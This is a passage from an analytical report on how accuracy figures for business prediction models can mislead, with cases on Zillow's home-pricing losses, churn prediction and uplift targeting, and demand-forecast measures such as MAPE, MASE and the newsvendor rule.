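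These explanations can all be partly true. Even if managers had added the full 7% to every offer, that would account for only 55% to 65% of the swing between the second and fourth quarters. According to the investors, the managers stepped in because the model was already getting prices wrong, though in the other direction. Most likely, Zillow's forecasts were less reliable than it had assumed, and buying fast and renovating slowly made the errors much more expensive.

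Other companies faced the same risk. *One Year Later (2022)*, an industry analysis, found that Zillow's larger rival Opendoor wrote down $573 million in the third quarter of 2022, nearly the same amount per home as Zillow had. The market had changed by then, so this doesn't prove that Zillow's losses were bad luck.

No court has decided between these accounts, and one may never do so, because Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the case. A judge must still approve the deal (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). In a similar case earlier that year, a federal judge in Arizona approved a $39 million settlement between an online home-selling company and retirement funds that alleged it had made false statements about its AI pricing algorithm (Mealey's, 2026, *Investors, Online Home-Selling Company Reach $39M Settlement In Stock-Drop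 Suit*).

Zillow still publishes the Zestimate's median errors on its website, which now lists them as 1.83% for listed homes and 7.01% for the rest. Both are lower than in 2021, but neither is enough for a company to decide whether to buy homes.

### Testing in order of time

Developers can find some of these faults by training a model on earlier cases and testing it on the latest ones, instead of mixing the cases at random. This matches the order in which the deployer will use the model. For example, to test a churn model on the fourth quarter, they give it only what the company knew about each customer on 1 October, and train it only on customers whose outcomes were known by then. This exposes the cancellation-desk column, because on 1 October it is still blank for the customers who will leave by December.

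The test should also be as hard as real use. If the company plans to retrain the model once a year, the developers should test it on cases up to a year newer than its training data. Repeating the test for several past quarters gives the buyer a range of results, and the worst quarter may be more informative than the average.

Testing a model on newer data won't expose its reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut still works. When Verma trained the fake-news models on older articles and tested them on newer ones, the best simple model had an AUC of 0.9993 and a precision of 97%, because Reuters kept the same house style throughout. The problem appeared only when the subject changed. A buyer should therefore ask for both a test on later data and a test on a client whose data the provider did not use in training.

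Tests on past data cannot include events that have not happened yet. Zillow ran simulations, but Barton told investors that the company had not modelled a market like that of 2021 as even possible.

### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

Once the model is in use, the best check is to compare its predictions with what happened. A business has to wait a quarter to fully check its churn predictions. Zillow had to wait until each home sold, and by then it had bought thousands more. Deployers can look for earlier signs while they wait.

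Some outcomes are known before the quarter ends. If customers leave at a steady pace and the company sends no offers, about a third of the quarter's leavers should have gone after one month, including about 830 of Model A's 2,500 correctly flagged customers. If only 400 have gone, something is wrong. The company should compare each quarter's flagged customers with earlier groups at the same age, because a group that has had one month to leave will look better than one that has had three.

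The company can also monitor the model's inputs and scores without any outcome data. A sudden rise in the share of new subscribers, or in the number of customers the model flags, is a reason to investigate but not proof of a problem, since the advertising campaign in the example above made Model A more profitable.

Li and colleagues estimate a model's performance from its scores alone. If the scores are calibrated, the average score among flagged customers estimates precision, so a fall in that average predicts a fall in precision. Their tool combines several ways of measuring a model's confidence to estimate accuracy, recall, precision, F1 and AUC. They tested it on six image tasks under 6,572 conditions, but not on business records. For real-world classification, its estimates had 43% less error than those of the best earlier methods.

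This approach mainly suits changes in the mix of cases, and the paper concentrates on changes in how images are produced. It can't detect concept drift like that in the heavy-user example, which would show up only in real outcomes. The customers and their scores look exactly as they did before, so the estimated precision would stay at its old level while the true precision fell from 41.7% to 16.7%.

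### How fast performance decays

Models lose accuracy at different rates. The best simple fake-news model lost almost no accuracy when Verma tested it on newer articles from the same sources, while Instacart's measure dropped by 32 points at the start of the pandemic and had only partly recovered three months later. Zillow's results went from better than its target range to worse than it within half a year. Loss of accuracy seems to depend more on changes in a model's market than on the model's age, so a fixed retraining schedule can be wasteful in quiet periods and too slow in a crisis. A company that checks outcomes every month can retrain when precision falls below a preset limit. For the subscription company, the obvious limit is the break-even probability of 16.7%, though it would be sensible to act well before precision falls that far.

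## Churn prediction and the customers worth contacting

Companies have predicted churn, the loss of customers, in much the same way for more than 25 years. They decide what counts as leaving, choose a time window, train a model on past customers, score the current ones and contact those with the highest scores.

In *Churn Reduction in the Wireless Industry* (2000), Mozer, Wolniewicz and colleagues describe an early attempt at churn prediction. They used an American mobile carrier's records of 46,744 subscribers, mostly businesses, from October to December 1998 to predict who would leave in January or February 1999. The carrier counted subscribers as lost only if they closed all their services, and 6.2% did. The team estimated that its best model would save the carrier $93 for every subscriber who would otherwise leave, assuming that the carrier could reach half of its subscribers and that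 a $75 incentive would keep 35% of the likely leavers. The team tested the predictions but not the 35% retention rate, because nobody had made any offers.

### How the definition of leaving changes the score

A subscriber who cancels has clearly left, but a shop's customers just stop buying. Suppose an online shop has 70,000 customers who buy every month and 30,000 who buy once a year, and it defines leaving as buying nothing for 90 days. In any 90 days, about 22,500 of the yearly buyers will buy nothing, although they are still customers. Suppose 3,500 of the monthly buyers really have stopped. A rule that flags every yearly buyer misses all 3,500 of them, yet by the 90-day definition it has 87% recall and is 89% accurate, 15 percentage points better than predicting that nobody leaves.

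*In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2018) suggests dividing the time since a customer's last purchase by that customer's usual gap between purchases. Six months without a purchase gives a ratio of 0.5 for a yearly buyer and 6 for a monthly one, and a ratio above 1 is a warning. The calculation needs several purchases per customer, and somebody still has to decide what ratio counts as a lost customer. *A methodology based on profitability criteria for defining the partial defection* (Clemente, San Matías and Giner-Bosch, 2014) proposes setting that threshold by profitability.

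Including customers on long contracts also makes a churn model look better. These customers are easy to predict because they seldom leave before the contract ends and often leave when it does, so Mozer and colleagues left them out. Suppose 60,000 of the subscription company's 100,000 customers have contracts that run past the end of the quarter. All 5,000 leavers are then among the other 40,000. If Model A flags only people in that group, its 6,000 errors are all there too. It is then 94% accurate across the whole company but 85% accurate among the customers who are free to leave, and the list of people to call is the same either way.

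*How Early Is Early Enough?* (2026), a study of data from the streaming service KKBox, found that the early warning signal came mainly from customers' contracts. A model that relies on this signal may have learned little about which customers are unhappy.

A longer prediction window raises the base rate of churn, which changes how good a given accuracy figure is. Models also tend to do better when customers are close to leaving, because people who are about to cancel often behave differently. By then it may be too late to keep them, but a company that acts earlier has less data and makes more mistakes.

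What counts as a success also depends on how long the company tracks customers after contacting them. *A churn prediction dataset from the telecom sector* (Verhelst, Mercier and colleagues, 2023) describes three Orange Belgium campaigns in which a call centre phoned the customers most at risk of leaving and the company recorded who left within two months. A customer who accepted a discount and left in the third month would count as saved.

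A company's retention rate can rise even when no customer becomes more likely to stay. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues give the example of 500 customers who each have a 70% chance of staying another year and 500 who each have a 20% chance. The company keeps 45% of its customers in the first year. In the fifth year it keeps 70% of those who remain, because nearly all the less loyal customers have already left. A provider that installed its software in the first year could wrongly claim credit for the increase.

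### Why the riskiest customers can be the wrong ones

Even with a sensible definition of churn, a risk score estimates how likely a customer is to leave if the company doesn't contact them. Whether to contact them depends on how much contact would change their behavior, which marketing researchers call uplift. For churn, uplift is the customer's chance of leaving without contact minus their chance of leaving with it.

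Researchers often describe four kinds of customer. "Lost causes" leave whatever the company does, and "sure things" stay anyway. "Persuadables" stay only if the company contacts them, and "sleeping dogs" leave only if it does. Nobody can observe which kind a particular customer is, because the company can't both contact and not contact the same person. But it can compare similar customers whom it did and didn't contact.

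A hypothetical phone company has 10,000 customers and perfect risk scores, meaning that each score equals the customer's true chance of leaving.

| Segment | Customers | Leave if left alone | Leave if called | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving out of the coverage area | 1,000 | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Unhappy about their bills | 1,000 | 50% | 58% | −8 points |
| Comparing prices | 1,000 | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
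| Using the service less | 1,000 | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| Settled | 6,000 | 2% | 2% | 0 points |

The company can call 2,000 people. Each call costs $10, including the offer, and each customer kept is worth $200.

| | Highest risk | Highest uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Customers called who would have left | 1,300 | 450 |
| Customers called who still leave | 1,360 | 200 |
| Precision | 65% | 22.5% |
| Accuracy | 87.3% | 70.3% |
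| Change in customers kept | −60 | +250 |
| Profit | −$32,000 | $30,000 |

Contacting the customers on the list with the higher precision and accuracy drives away more of them than it saves. Better risk scores wouldn't help, since these are already exact.

The earlier calculations for the subscription company avoided this problem by assuming that 30% of would-be leavers accept an offer, whoever they are. Uplift is then always 30% of risk, so ranking customers by uplift gives the same order as ranking them by risk. The case for ranking by uplift depends on whether real customers respond in ways that their risk of leaving doesn't predict, which takes an experiment to find out.

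### The call that raised churn

Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, ran a randomized experiment with a South American mobile operator. They took 64,147 customers who would have paid less on a bigger plan, and assigned 54,089 of them to get a phone call recommending one. Customers who agreed to upgrade also got $15 of extra credit a month for three months. The other 10,058 got no call.

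In the next three months, 10.0% of the customers assigned to get a call left, compared with 6.4% of those without one. The difference of 3.6 points, or roughly 1,900 extra departures, has a standard error of 0.3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The team suggests two reasons. First, the call may have broken a habit. Even customers who turned down the offer were more likely than the control group to change plans later (8.2% against 6.5%), and people who discover that changing plans is easy may also look at competitors. Second, the call may have reminded customers how much they were spending. "It's a wake-up call," Ascarza said in Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*.

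The calls raised churn by 4.6 percentage points among customers whose spending had been falling and by 2.4 points among those whose spending had been rising. Without a call, the two groups left at nearly the same rate, 6.3% and 6.6%, so predicted churn risk would barely have distinguished them.

Comparing only the people who accepted the upgrade with the control group would wrongly suggest that the campaign worked. Of the 828 who accepted, 5.9% left, compared with 6.4% of the control group, but people who accept an upgrade were probably less likely to leave in the first place. The comparison also leaves out the 53,261 people who declined, of whom 10.1% left.

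The experiment tested a single offer from one company, and the operator chose customers because they were overpaying, not because a model had scored them as risky. Some of the extra customers who left might have done so a few months later anyway. The experiment shows that a well-meant call can do harm, but it doesn't directly compare choosing customers by risk with choosing them by uplift.

### Choosing by response and by profit

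Ascarza made that comparison in *Retention Futility* (2018), using data from two more experiments. A mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up, and a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters. She proposes that a company try its offer on a random sample of customers, use the results to model which kinds of customer respond, and then send the offer to similar customers in the rest of its database.

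According to the American Marketing Association's announcement, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing which customers to contact by their expected response instead of their risk of leaving reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave increased churn.

*Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, Grewal's notice of another award for the same paper, describes these comparisons as simulations. Random assignment makes them possible, because an analyst can find the customers any rule would have picked and compare those who got the offer with those who didn't. This is a fair way to test a rule, but it gives weaker evidence than running both rules side by side in a new campaign.

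Uplift in churn still ignores how much each customer is worth. Suppose a $10 call lowers the chance of leaving by 10 percentage points for a customer worth $100 and by 6 points for a customer worth $400. On average, the first call returns $10 and only breaks even, while the second returns $24. In *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, Lemmens and Gupta (2020) train a model to rank customers by the profit from making them an offer, based on how it changes their departures and later spending, minus its cost. Their method weights training errors by the profit at stake and also chooses how many customers to contact.

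In two field experiments, their approach was significantly more profitable than competing models. The size of the gain is less clear. Rotterdam School of Management (2020), where Lemmens taught, reported that a single campaign could raise a firm's overall profit by at least 4%, but described this as the researchers' speculation. It also summarised a Forbes article as saying that companies could more than double their profits from retention. Both could be true, since profit from retention is much smaller than overall profit, but neither is a measured result.

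### Newer tests

*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes a subscription-based online retailer that had been messaging every customer whose retention score was below 0.391. In a randomised test, some groups reacted badly to the messages. A model of customers' responses was then used to select only about 6.5% of customers to contact, and the estimated retention rate was 2.35% higher, in relative terms, than under the old rule.

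*Segment Discovery* (2024) gives the same figures, almost certainly from the same test, and shows how uncertain they are. It estimates how the new policy would have performed by applying two standard formulas to the test data. Both formulas give extra weight to customers who happened to get the treatment the policy would have chosen, but they average the results differently. The estimated improvement in retention over messaging nobody is 3.9% with one formula and 1.3% with the other.

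The higher figure is hard to believe. If 90% of customers would have stayed anyway, it means that messaging 6.5 of every 100 customers kept about 3.5 who would otherwise have left. More than half of those contacted would have had to change their minds because of one message. The lower figure implies nearly one in five, which still seems high.

The effects reported in live tests are smaller. *LCM-Promo* (2026) describes a model that the food-delivery company iFood used to choose promotions for lapsed customers. In a randomised test against an existing method, the model raised conversions by 1% and cut promotion costs by 6%, and iFood then used it for all its lapsed customers. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) tested a recommendation system designed to keep users from leaving a job-matching site. Churn fell, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

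Customer records may also contain only part of what a company needs to know. In a study of how companies can learn from repeated experiments, Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) found that about 80% of the gains from personalised targeting came from hidden differences in how customers respond. The rest came from characteristics that a company can observe.

Despite this research, risk scores remain common. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) proposes a system that shows staff the main reasons for a customer's score and looks up an action for each. For example, a customer who pays by electronic check gets an incentive to switch to automatic payment. This assumes that switching makes people stay, but loyal people may be more likely to choose automatic payment. The paper suggests later training an uplift model on the campaign's results.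 But those results will only show who left after an offer, unless the company also withholds offers from a random group of flagged customers.

### Profit as a measure of the model

Most companies will buy or build a risk model anyway, so researchers have looked for better ways to score one. Verbraken and colleagues introduced the best-known, expected maximum profit, in 2012. It starts from the profit on each customer the company contacts:

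- a would-be leaver brings in (acceptance rate × (customer value − offer cost)) − contact cost
- a customer who would have stayed costs the offer plus the contact

The measure assumes that customers who would have stayed always take the offer. It uses the same customer value and costs for everybody, but treats the acceptance rate as uncertain and describes it with a beta distribution, a bell-like curve. For each possible acceptance rate, it calculates the profit from the most profitable number of contacts. It then averages these profits, giving more weight to likelier rates.

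Suppose a customer is worth $200, an offer costs $10 and a contact costs $1. Suppose also that the lists from Model A and Model C earlier in this report are two cut-offs on the same ranking, with 6,000 and 1,500 customers. If 30% of would-be leavers accept, the long list earns $101,500 and the short one $50,500. If only 10% accept, the long list earns $6,500 and the short one $12,500. If these two rates are equally likely, the expected maximum profit is $57,000, the average of the best result at each rate. But a company has to choose its list before it knows the rate, so the best it can do is use the long list, which averages $54,000.

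A bigger limitation is that the measure gives every would-be leaver the same chance of accepting and assumes that contact never makes anyone leave. Because of the second assumption, it can't describe the South American campaign at any acceptance rate, even zero.

Manzoor, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *e-Profits*, object mainly to assigning every customer the same value. Their measure estimates each customer's value from monthly revenue, the profit margin, and the chance that customers with the same tenure will stay. *A predict-and-optimize approach to profit-driven churn prevention* (2023) also uses individual values, but to choose which customers to contact.

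In a worked example from *e-Profits*, a model flags three customers. Two were going to leave. Each of them is worth $150 and costs $20 to contact, for a gain of $130. The third would have stayed and costs $31.20, so the total gain is $228.80.

This calculation assumes that every would-be leaver the company contacts stays and brings in full value. If only 30% did, each one contacted would add $25 on average and the total would be $18.80. If fewer than about 24% did, the campaign would lose money. Although *e-Profits* treats customer value more realistically than expected maximum profit does, its assumption about how often offers work is much less realistic.

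Manzoor and colleagues compared six models on two public telecom datasets. In one, the most accurate model (80.9%) had about half the *e-Profits* of CatBoost (79.7%) among the most valuable fifth of customers. In the other, the most accurate model also had the highest total *e-Profits*. Both datasets have 7,043 customers and appear to be versions of the same sample data about a fictional company, so the second dataset is not much of an independent check.

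Some models that the researchers had tuned for expected maximum profit scored zero on *e-Profits* in the top fifth. The researchers attribute this to the older measure's fixed assumptions, but the cut-off is a more likely cause. Expected maximum profit is calculated at the most profitable cut-off, so a model that ranks customers well can do well on it even if its scores are too low. *e-Profits* counts only the customers the model flags. After this tuning, XGBoost ranked customers nearly as well as before but flagged very few of them.

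### When ranking by risk is good enough

A customer with a 2% chance of leaving can't have an uplift above 2 points. If a customer is worth $200, a $10 call needs an uplift of 5 points to pay for itself, so a company can safely ignore anyone whose risk is below 5%. A calibrated risk score can therefore rule out most customers without an experiment, but it can't identify which of the remaining customers to call.

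Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, go further and argue that companies don't need accurate estimates of uplift to make good decisions. Suppose an offer is profitable if it raises a customer's chance of staying by at least 1 percentage point. A model that estimates 20 points when the true effect is 5 is badly wrong, but the company still correctly makes the offer. A model that estimates 0.5 when the true effect is 1.5 is much closer, but it leads the company to withhold a profitable offer. Companies may be able to choose customers by churn risk, which they already have plenty of data to predict, if riskier customers also tend to respond more to offers.

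Data for estimating uplift are hard to collect because the company has to choose at random who gets the offer, whereas a risk model can learn from every past customer. Suppose the subscription company tests its offer on 10,000 customers by sending it to a random half of them. If the offer cuts churn from 5% to 3.5%, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.8 points, so the company can be fairly sure that the offer works. But if it divides the same customers into ten equal segments to see who responds, the margin of error in each is about 2.5 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point effect.

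Larger tests help identify groups of customers worth contacting, but not individuals. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) tested uplift models on an advertising dataset from the company Criteo, which is larger than most churn teams' datasets. Of the models' estimates for individual people, 98% were too uncertain to classify, but the 20% of people whom the best model ranked highest accounted for 78% of the extra conversions.

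With less data, the list of customers to contact can become unreliable. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Stability-Aware Uplift Policy Selection for Customer Retention*, found that the uplift method with the highest revenue often chose quite different customers when they repeated the training. Uplift models beat a conventional model when the researchers simulated a randomised offer. But the conventional model earned more when they used contract type as a stand-in for an offer, which meant that the "treated" customers already differed from the others.

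Verhelst and colleagues trained a plain risk model and two uplift models on 11,896 high-risk customers from Orange Belgium's campaigns. The company had randomly chosen not to contact about a quarter of them. The risk model did at least as well as the uplift models, and Orange Belgium had seen the same in practice. But the scores were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.19, and each varied by about 0.4 between runs, so the order means little. The study is also a poor test of how to choose from the whole customer base, because all the customers were already high-risk.

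They also estimated that 3.5% of these customers were persuadable and 3.2% were sleeping dogs, with almost no lost causes. These shares mostly reflect the method. It assumes that, among customers with similar records, whether someone would leave if called is unrelated to whether they would leave if not called, and the records explained less than 2% of the uncertainty about who would leave. Treating the overall churn rates with and without a call as independent gives nearly the same shares.

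Overall, 3.4% of the customers Orange Belgium assigned to get a call left the company, compared with 3.6% of the control group. Given the number of customers in the test, the calls could have reduced churn by as much as 1 percentage point or increased it by as much as 0.6. Orange Belgium can't tell from this test whether its calls kept any customers, and it couldn't have learned this from a more accurate churn model either.

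## Demand forecasts and the stock decisions they feed

The shop's coat forecasts, described earlier, were 33% or 85% accurate depending on the method of calculation. When a forecast covers several products, a provider has even more methods to choose from. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and they sell 150 and 50. Taking accuracy as 100% minus the error, a provider could truthfully report any of these figures:

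- 100% on the total, because the shop forecast 200 units and sold 200.
- 50% by weighted absolute percentage error (WMAPE), which adds up the errors whatever their direction (50 + 50) and divides by total sales (200).
- 33% by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the measure behind the 85% for the coats, because the two errors are 33% and 100% of sales and average 67%.

The other method used for the coats, counting the forecasts within 20% of actual sales, gives 0% here. *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a scorecard for a car manufacturer's spare parts that does this count both by number of parts and by share of revenue. About a tenth of the parts bring in 80% of the revenue, so if only the forecasts for those parts fell within the tolerance, accuracy would be 80% by revenue and about 10% by number of parts.

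### How a measure can favour the worse forecast

Suppose the shop had forecast 50 units for each product instead of 100.

| Accuracy | Forecast of 100 each | Forecast of 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| On the total | 100% | 50% |
| WMAPE | 50% | 50% |
| MAPE | 33% | 67% |

If a shop's sales forecasts go from twice its actual sales to half, their mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) falls from 100% to 50%, which could be described as doubling their accuracy. A forecast can't be more than 100% too low, but it can be any percentage too high, so MAPE penalises high forecasts more heavily. Developers who tune a model to minimise MAPE will therefore tend to get one that forecasts low, and a shop that uses it to order stock will often run short.

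Forecast bias, the average of forecast minus actual sales, reveals this problem. It is zero for the first forecast and −50 units per product for the second. But a bias of zero doesn't mean the errors are small, since the first forecast missed both products by 50 units.

Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares a forecast with a baseline:

MASE = average absolute error of the forecast / average absolute error of a naive rule on past data

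The naive rule is usually "next month equals last month", or "next December equals last December" for seasonal products. If a product's sales have typically changed by 40 units from one month to the next, an average forecast error of 50 units gives a MASE of 1.25. MASE doesn't convert naturally into a percentage, which may be why it appears more often in research than in sales brochures.

### Zero sales

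MAPE divides each forecast error by actual sales, so it can't be calculated when a product sells nothing, and it can become very large when a product sells very little. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) had to set it aside for this reason in *Beyond Accuracy*, which forecasts daily sales of a group of foods in Walmart's Californian stores.

WMAPE and MASE still work, but they can give a useless forecast a better score than a useful one. Suppose a spare part sells nothing in seven weeks out of ten and five units in each of the other three, an average of 1.5 units a week.

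| Forecast every week | Average absolute error | Accuracy by WMAPE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1.5 | 0% | −1.5 |
| 1.5 units | 2.1 | −40% | 0 |

The forecast of zero has the smaller average absolute error, because it is exactly right in seven weeks out of ten. In general, the forecast with the lowest average absolute error is the median, the middle value when sales are ranked by size. The median is zero for any product that sells nothing in more than half of all periods. MASE ranks the two forecasts the same way, because it divides both errors by the same number.

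*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) simulated a product with demand in 30% of periods and an average of five units each time. Forecasting zero in every period had the lowest mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of all the methods tested, at 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 for forecasting the average of past sales. A business that ordered stock according to the forecast with the best MASE would never have any to sell. The average of past sales did better than zero on squared error, which gives large misses more weight.

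### Totals, time periods and horizons

Errors in different directions cancel out when a company adds up its forecasts, so accuracy figures are usually better for totals than for individual shops or products. If a chain's 100 shops each sell 1,000 units a month and each forecast is typically off by 30%, the total is off by only about 3%, provided that the errors are independent. Weekly errors cancel out in the same way when a provider reports monthly figures for a shop that orders weekly. The figure for the total is useful for setting a budget, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular shop will have a particular product.

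Forecast ranges can't be added up like single-number forecasts, as Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) point out in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for a drug-sales forecasting system. Suppose 100 independent products each have an 80% chance of selling between 80 and 120 units. Adding up the low ends and the high ends gives a range of 8,000 to 12,000, but total sales have an 80% chance of being between about 9,800 and 10,200.

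Forecasts further into the future usually have larger errors, but MASE normally divides those errors by the naive rule's average error one step ahead. If a product's sales drift at random, the naive rule makes errors about twice as large four weeks ahead as one week ahead, so it would score about 2 itself at four weeks. A MASE above 1 over a long horizon therefore doesn't mean that the naive rule would have done better.

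Bias matters more as the horizon grows, because errors in the same direction add up in full. With independent errors of about 5 units a week, a forecast of total demand over six weeks will be off by about 12 units. A bias of only 2 units a week adds up to the same error.

Businesses ordering stock need to know how accurate a forecast is for the time when the goods will arrive. An order placed today for delivery in three weeks depends on demand three weeks from now, and accuracy measured one week ahead doesn't show how good that forecast is. Buyers should also ask whether the forecast was updated during the test. Kazemzadeh and Naderi warn that testers who feed in each day's real sales are testing a series of updated forecasts and can't present the result as the accuracy of a single 30-day forecast.

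Stockouts can hide forecast errors at any horizon. If customers want 100 units but the shop has only 80, its records show sales of 80, and a forecast of 80 looks perfect. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes retail data in which products were out of stock, with zero sales, in about 11% of weekly records. Szabłowski treated those weeks as missing so that the model would not learn zero demand from them.

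### Nike in 2001

Large companies have lost money by ordering the wrong mix of products. In February 2001, Nike warned investors that its sales for the quarter would be up to $100 million lower than planned. It blamed problems with a new system for planning supply and demand, which had left it with too few of some shoes and too many of others.

Nike had bought the planning software from i2 Technologies, which replied that Nike had customised it heavily and had not installed it as i2 recommended. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. Nike's explanation covered the whole planning system and the processes around it, so the lost sales don't show that the forecasting method itself was at fault. A planning system can also fail when it receives bad data or sends the wrong orders to factories.

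Whatever the cause, surpluses and shortages like Nike's can cancel out in a company-wide total. An accuracy figure for total shoe sales could therefore look acceptable while the company was missing sales of its popular models and discounting the others. (Zillow's losses on houses, described earlier, were different because the errors mostly went the same way.)

### Why an order needs a range

Even a good forecast of average demand doesn't tell a shop how many units to order, because running short and overstocking usually cost different amounts. Suppose that each unit the shop runs short costs $5 in lost profit and each unit left over costs $1. The shop should keep adding units to its order as long as the next one is worth having. Let q be the chance that demand will be no higher than the quantity already in the order. The next unit will be left over with probability q and will prevent a shortage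 with probability 1 − q, so it is worth ordering if:

(1 − q) × $5 > q × $1, so q < 5/6

The shop should stop at the quantity that has an 83% chance of covering demand, which is the 83rd percentile of demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. In general:

target percentile = shortage cost / (shortage cost + overstocking cost)

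The shop applies the same reasoning as the break-even rule for retention offers and stocks any unit with more than a one-in-six chance of being needed.

To apply the rule, the shop needs to know how widely demand might vary. In the following table, two providers forecast sales of 100 units. With the first provider's forecast, demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. The second provider's forecast is twice as precise, so the range is 75 to 125.

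| Range of demand | Order | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 | 100 (the forecast) | $75 |
| 50 to 150 | 133 (the 83rd percentile) | $42 |
| 75 to 125 | 100 (the forecast) | $37.50 |
| 75 to 125 | 117 (the 83rd percentile) | $21 |

Ordering stock at the right percentile of the demand forecast saves nearly as much as switching to the more precise provider, and doing both cuts the cost by almost three quarters. A provider's accuracy figure can reflect only the gain in precision.

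The cost of overstocking depends on what happens to the leftovers. An unsold tin of soup takes up shelf space until the next week, but a shop may have to sell a winter coat at a loss in March. If each leftover coat costs the shop $5, the same as a missed sale, the stock target falls to the 50th percentile of forecast demand.

Szabłowski used the newsvendor rule to win the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, a contest that scored entrants on cost instead of accuracy. Entrants ordered stock each week for 599 shop-product combinations, and every order took two weeks to arrive. A unit of lost sales cost 1.0 and a unit of leftover stock cost 0.2 per week, which again gives a target of 83.3%. The winning entry forecast demand for the delivery week, then added a buffer that grew with the square root of the forecast. Szabłowski chose the buffer size that would have cost least in earlier weeks.

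The entry's total cost was 13.2% lower than that of the organisers' benchmark, which forecast demand with a moving average and kept four weeks of stock. The two differed in both the forecast and the ordering rule, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the saving.

### More accurate forecasts, fewer complete orders

In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) tested whether a company that picks its most accurate forecasting method also provides the best service. They used records from a logistics company that supplies spare parts under contract. Its customers often order several parts at once, and an order counts as fulfilled only if every part is available. If each of five parts is in stock 90% of the time, and shortages are independent, only about 59% of orders for all five will be complete.

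The records cover 81 months and about 4,000 parts, and 70% of the monthly demand figures are zero. The researchers compared 38 forecasting methods, from moving averages to pretrained models. They used each method with the same stocking rule, which covers expected demand over seven months (six for delivery and one between reviews) and adds safety stock. Then they replayed 20,330 real orders to see how many the company could have filled completely.

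The methods' rankings by accuracy and by share of orders filled had a correlation of −0.555, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. More accurate methods therefore tended to fill fewer orders. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.78 to −0.26, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Method | Accuracy rank | MASE | Complete orders | Stock held (naive rule = 1) |
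|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 0.80 | 55.8% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small (pretrained) | 3 | 0.90 | 56.7% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 8 | 1.04 | 54.4% | 0.37 |
| Naive rule (repeat last month) | 11 | 1.15 | 62.7% | 1.00 |
| Croston's method | 35 | 3.38 | 85.8% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 37 | 3.55 | 90.6% | 1.49 |

Croston's method, which dates from 1972, separately forecasts the size of orders and the gaps between them. ADIDA adds up demand over longer periods before forecasting it.

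The accuracy ranking depends on how the researchers combined the errors. They used a variant of MASE that compares each forecast with a baseline, a three-month average over the same period. The weighted moving average ranked first when they averaged the scores of the individual parts that appear in the orders. TimesFM ranked first when they divided each method's total error by the baseline's total error across their full set of parts.

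### The role of forecast bias

Croston's method forecasts some demand every month, even though many months have no orders. More than half of its total error comes from those months, compared with about a quarter for the naive rule. These errors make the method look very inaccurate, but a business that follows its forecasts also has parts on the shelf before customers order them. In a sample of 500 parts, its forecasts over a year were too high by an average of 8.9 units per part, while those from TimesFM were too low by 8.3 units.

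The researchers also multiplied every TimesFM forecast by a constant and measured the effect on a simpler measure of service, the share of each part's demand periods that the stock covered in full. Cutting the forecasts by a quarter gave the lowest error but reduced service from 63.6% to 58.5%. Raising the original forecasts by 39%, which roughly removed the bias, improved service to 67.7% and increased the value of the stock by 76%.

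Some of the reversal therefore comes from spending more on stock to get better service. Croston's method led to nearly four times as much stock as TimesFM. The stocking rule also used the same safety factor for every method, although a company could use a larger one for a method that forecasts low. When the researchers chose the factor that minimised cost for each method, the correlation weakened to −0.278, which could be due to chance. When they chose the factor that filled the most orders, it was −0.384. Accuracy was still a poor guide to service, but the claim that accurate methods do worse depends partly on giving every method the same safety factor.

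Even with the largest safety factor in the test, TimesFM and the weighted moving average filled only 57% to 63% of orders, while the methods that forecast high reached 97% to 98%. This may be because the safety stock is a multiple of each method's own estimate of how much demand varies, so a larger factor adds little stock if that estimate is too low.

### Correcting a pretrained model

Chin and colleagues traced some of the bias in another pretrained model, Chronos-2, to how it prepares data. Before forecasting, it subtracts the average of a product's past demand and divides by the standard deviation, which puts products with different demand levels on the same scale. If a product has no demand in most months, its average is close to zero. Across these parts, the median average monthly demand was 0.47 units overall, but 2.10 in months with any demand.

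The team replaced the overall average and standard deviation with those of the months that had demand, which required no retraining. Forecast error (MASE) rose from 0.831 to 0.948, but the bias almost disappeared and the share of complete orders rose from 54% to 63%.

That is a real gain from a small change, but it only brings the model level with the naive rule, at 62.7%. The paper's example of a service target is to fill 80% of orders on at least 80% of the equipment fleets that the contract covers. The corrected model reached that fill rate on 15% of fleets, up from 5%, and Croston's method reached it on 88%. The paper also reports that the simpler measure of service rose from 77.5% to 92.0%. That measure is calculated for each part separately, so it is much less informative for a company that sells complete orders.

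### When better forecasts do cut costs

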